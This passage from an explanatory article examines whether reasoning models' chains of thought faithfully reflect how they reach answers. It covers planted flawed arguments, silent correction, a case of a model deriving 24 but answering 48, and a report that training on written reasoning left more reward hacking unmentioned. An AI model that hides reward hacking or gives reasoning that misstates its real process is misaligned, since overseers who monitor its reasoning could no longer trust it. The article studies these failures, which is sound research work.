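Having room to redo the sum may also explain why these models recovered while those in Garcia's test followed the last line. In that test, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a close relative of these models, only had to state a result, and it gave the planted answer 98% of the time. A model normally writes out a short solution after its thinking block, and it can reach the correct figure while doing so. No experiment has yet compared the two formats in the same model.

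Silent correction is rare when nobody tampers with the thinking. On the original problems, a wrong conclusion in the thinking preceded a right reply in at most 1.9% of cases. The thinking and the reply were both right or both wrong at least 97% of the time.

*RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) measured the faithfulness of 12 open reasoning models on 7,186 problems in seven areas. For each problem, OpenAI's o3 wrote a subtly flawed argument for a wrong answer, and the researchers placed it at the start of the model's thinking. They counted a model as faithful on a problem if it met two conditions. First, its reasoning, explanation and answer had to agree, or it had to say what was wrong with the earlier part. Second, the planted argument had to change its reasoning or its answer.

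By this standard, 49.7% of the results were unfaithful. The share of faithful results was lowest for code (24%) and mathematics (28%) and highest for legal questions (70%). Qwen3-32B scored 73% and gpt-oss-120b 27.5%.

Most failures occurred only after the planted argument, and inconsistency in the models' undisturbed output was comparatively rare, so the result doesn't show that half of all chains of thought misreport how the model got its answer. When a model spots the flaw, explains it and returns to its original answer, it has done the best it could as far as deference is concerned. The second condition still counts it as unfaithful, because neither its reasoning nor its answer differs from what it would have produced anyway.

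Faithfulness and good judgement don't always coincide in simpler cases either. A model with a bad argument in its thinking can faithfully follow it to a wrong answer, or drop it without comment and be right. Han, Lee and Do find no reliable link between accuracy and faithfulness once they allow for differences between models and tasks.

Training on right answers may encourage models to drop an argument silently. Adding reinforcement learning to models that had already learned from example solutions reduced the faithful share from 60% to 46% in MiMo-7B and from 61% to 51% in Olmo-3-7B. The rewards mostly depend on the format and the final answer, so a model gets the same reward whether it drops an argument silently or says why it was wrong. But reinforcement learning alone left MiMo-7B at 59%, about where it had started, so these rewards can't fully explain the drop.

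### Working out 24 and answering 48

Anthropic reports a stranger kind of disagreement in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes tests of the model before release. During training, the model sometimes alternated between two answers, which the company calls "answer thrashing". In one case, it repeatedly and correctly calculated the area of a triangle as 24, but then wrote 48. It wrote, "I keep writing 48 by accident", derived 24 again, and gave 48 as its final answer.

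The cause seems to have been a mistake in the training data. The answer key listed 48 for this problem, so training had rewarded the model for that answer. Anthropic traced the "48" to an internal feature that promotes writing 48 and was already active while the model was reading the problem. A separate tool that puts internal activity into words produced the explanation that the standard answer was 48.

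This is a very clear example of a model failing to defer to its own reasoning. The model had an answer before the chain began and still gave it at the end, even though the chain repeatedly contradicted it. The usual explanations for sticking with an early answer don't apply, since the model had done the algebra correctly and had written that 48 was wrong.

It is also an extreme case. Anthropic often saw the behaviour on problems with a wrong answer key, and didn't see such distress in ordinary pilot use. When Dang and colleagues planted a wrong answer with a lighter form of training, their model still usually reached the right one through its reasoning. A memorized answer can evidently override sound reasoning, but this seems to require direct and repeated reward.

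The chain of thought showed both the correct derivation and the model's failure to act on it. A chain of thought can be an accurate account of the reasoning without determining the answer.

### Record or justification?

The simplest way to test whether a chain of thought contributes to the answer is to ask the same question without one. If accuracy collapses, as it did on Garcia's school mathematics problems, the steps are helping to produce the answer. If accuracy stays the same, as it did for Gemma 2 9B on anachronisms, the chain may only justify an answer the model already had, or it may accurately describe what the model took into account before writing anything. We can't tell which from the text.

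How much a reader should trust a late answer depends on whether reasoning helps with that kind of question. Suppose a model gets 60% of questions right immediately and 80% after reasoning, and the improvement comes entirely from problems that need several steps. Written reasoning is then a good reason to prefer the late answer on those problems, but the reader should judge a late answer to a recall question by how often the model is right without reasoning.

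Reasoning text is also more likely to record how the model reached its answer if it comes before the answer stabilizes. Text after that point is more likely to check or justify the answer. Checking can still be useful, as Kang and colleagues' stopping experiment showed.

Written reasoning that contributes to an answer can still omit other influences on it. A model might need every line of its algebra and still lean towards option A because of a pattern in its examples, as in Turpin and colleagues' experiment. Training can make such omissions more common. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) about a small run that trained on the model's written reasoning. According to the passage, terms related to reward hacking (earning reward by cheating at the task) became 61% less frequent during the run, while the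 share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

A reader with only one chain can still check whether the answer follows from the steps. That would expose the triangle answer, Garcia's planted last lines and the steered chains whose conclusions don't follow. It wouldn't expose the chain about Messi, which reasons correctly from a false premise, so the reader has to check the facts as well. A mismatch also doesn't show whether the steps or the answer is wrong. In the triangle case the steps were right and the answer was wrong, while the DeepSeek-R1 models silently corrected mistakes in their steps and reached the right answer. The sensible response to a mismatch is to work through the problem again, or have the model do so in a fresh session.
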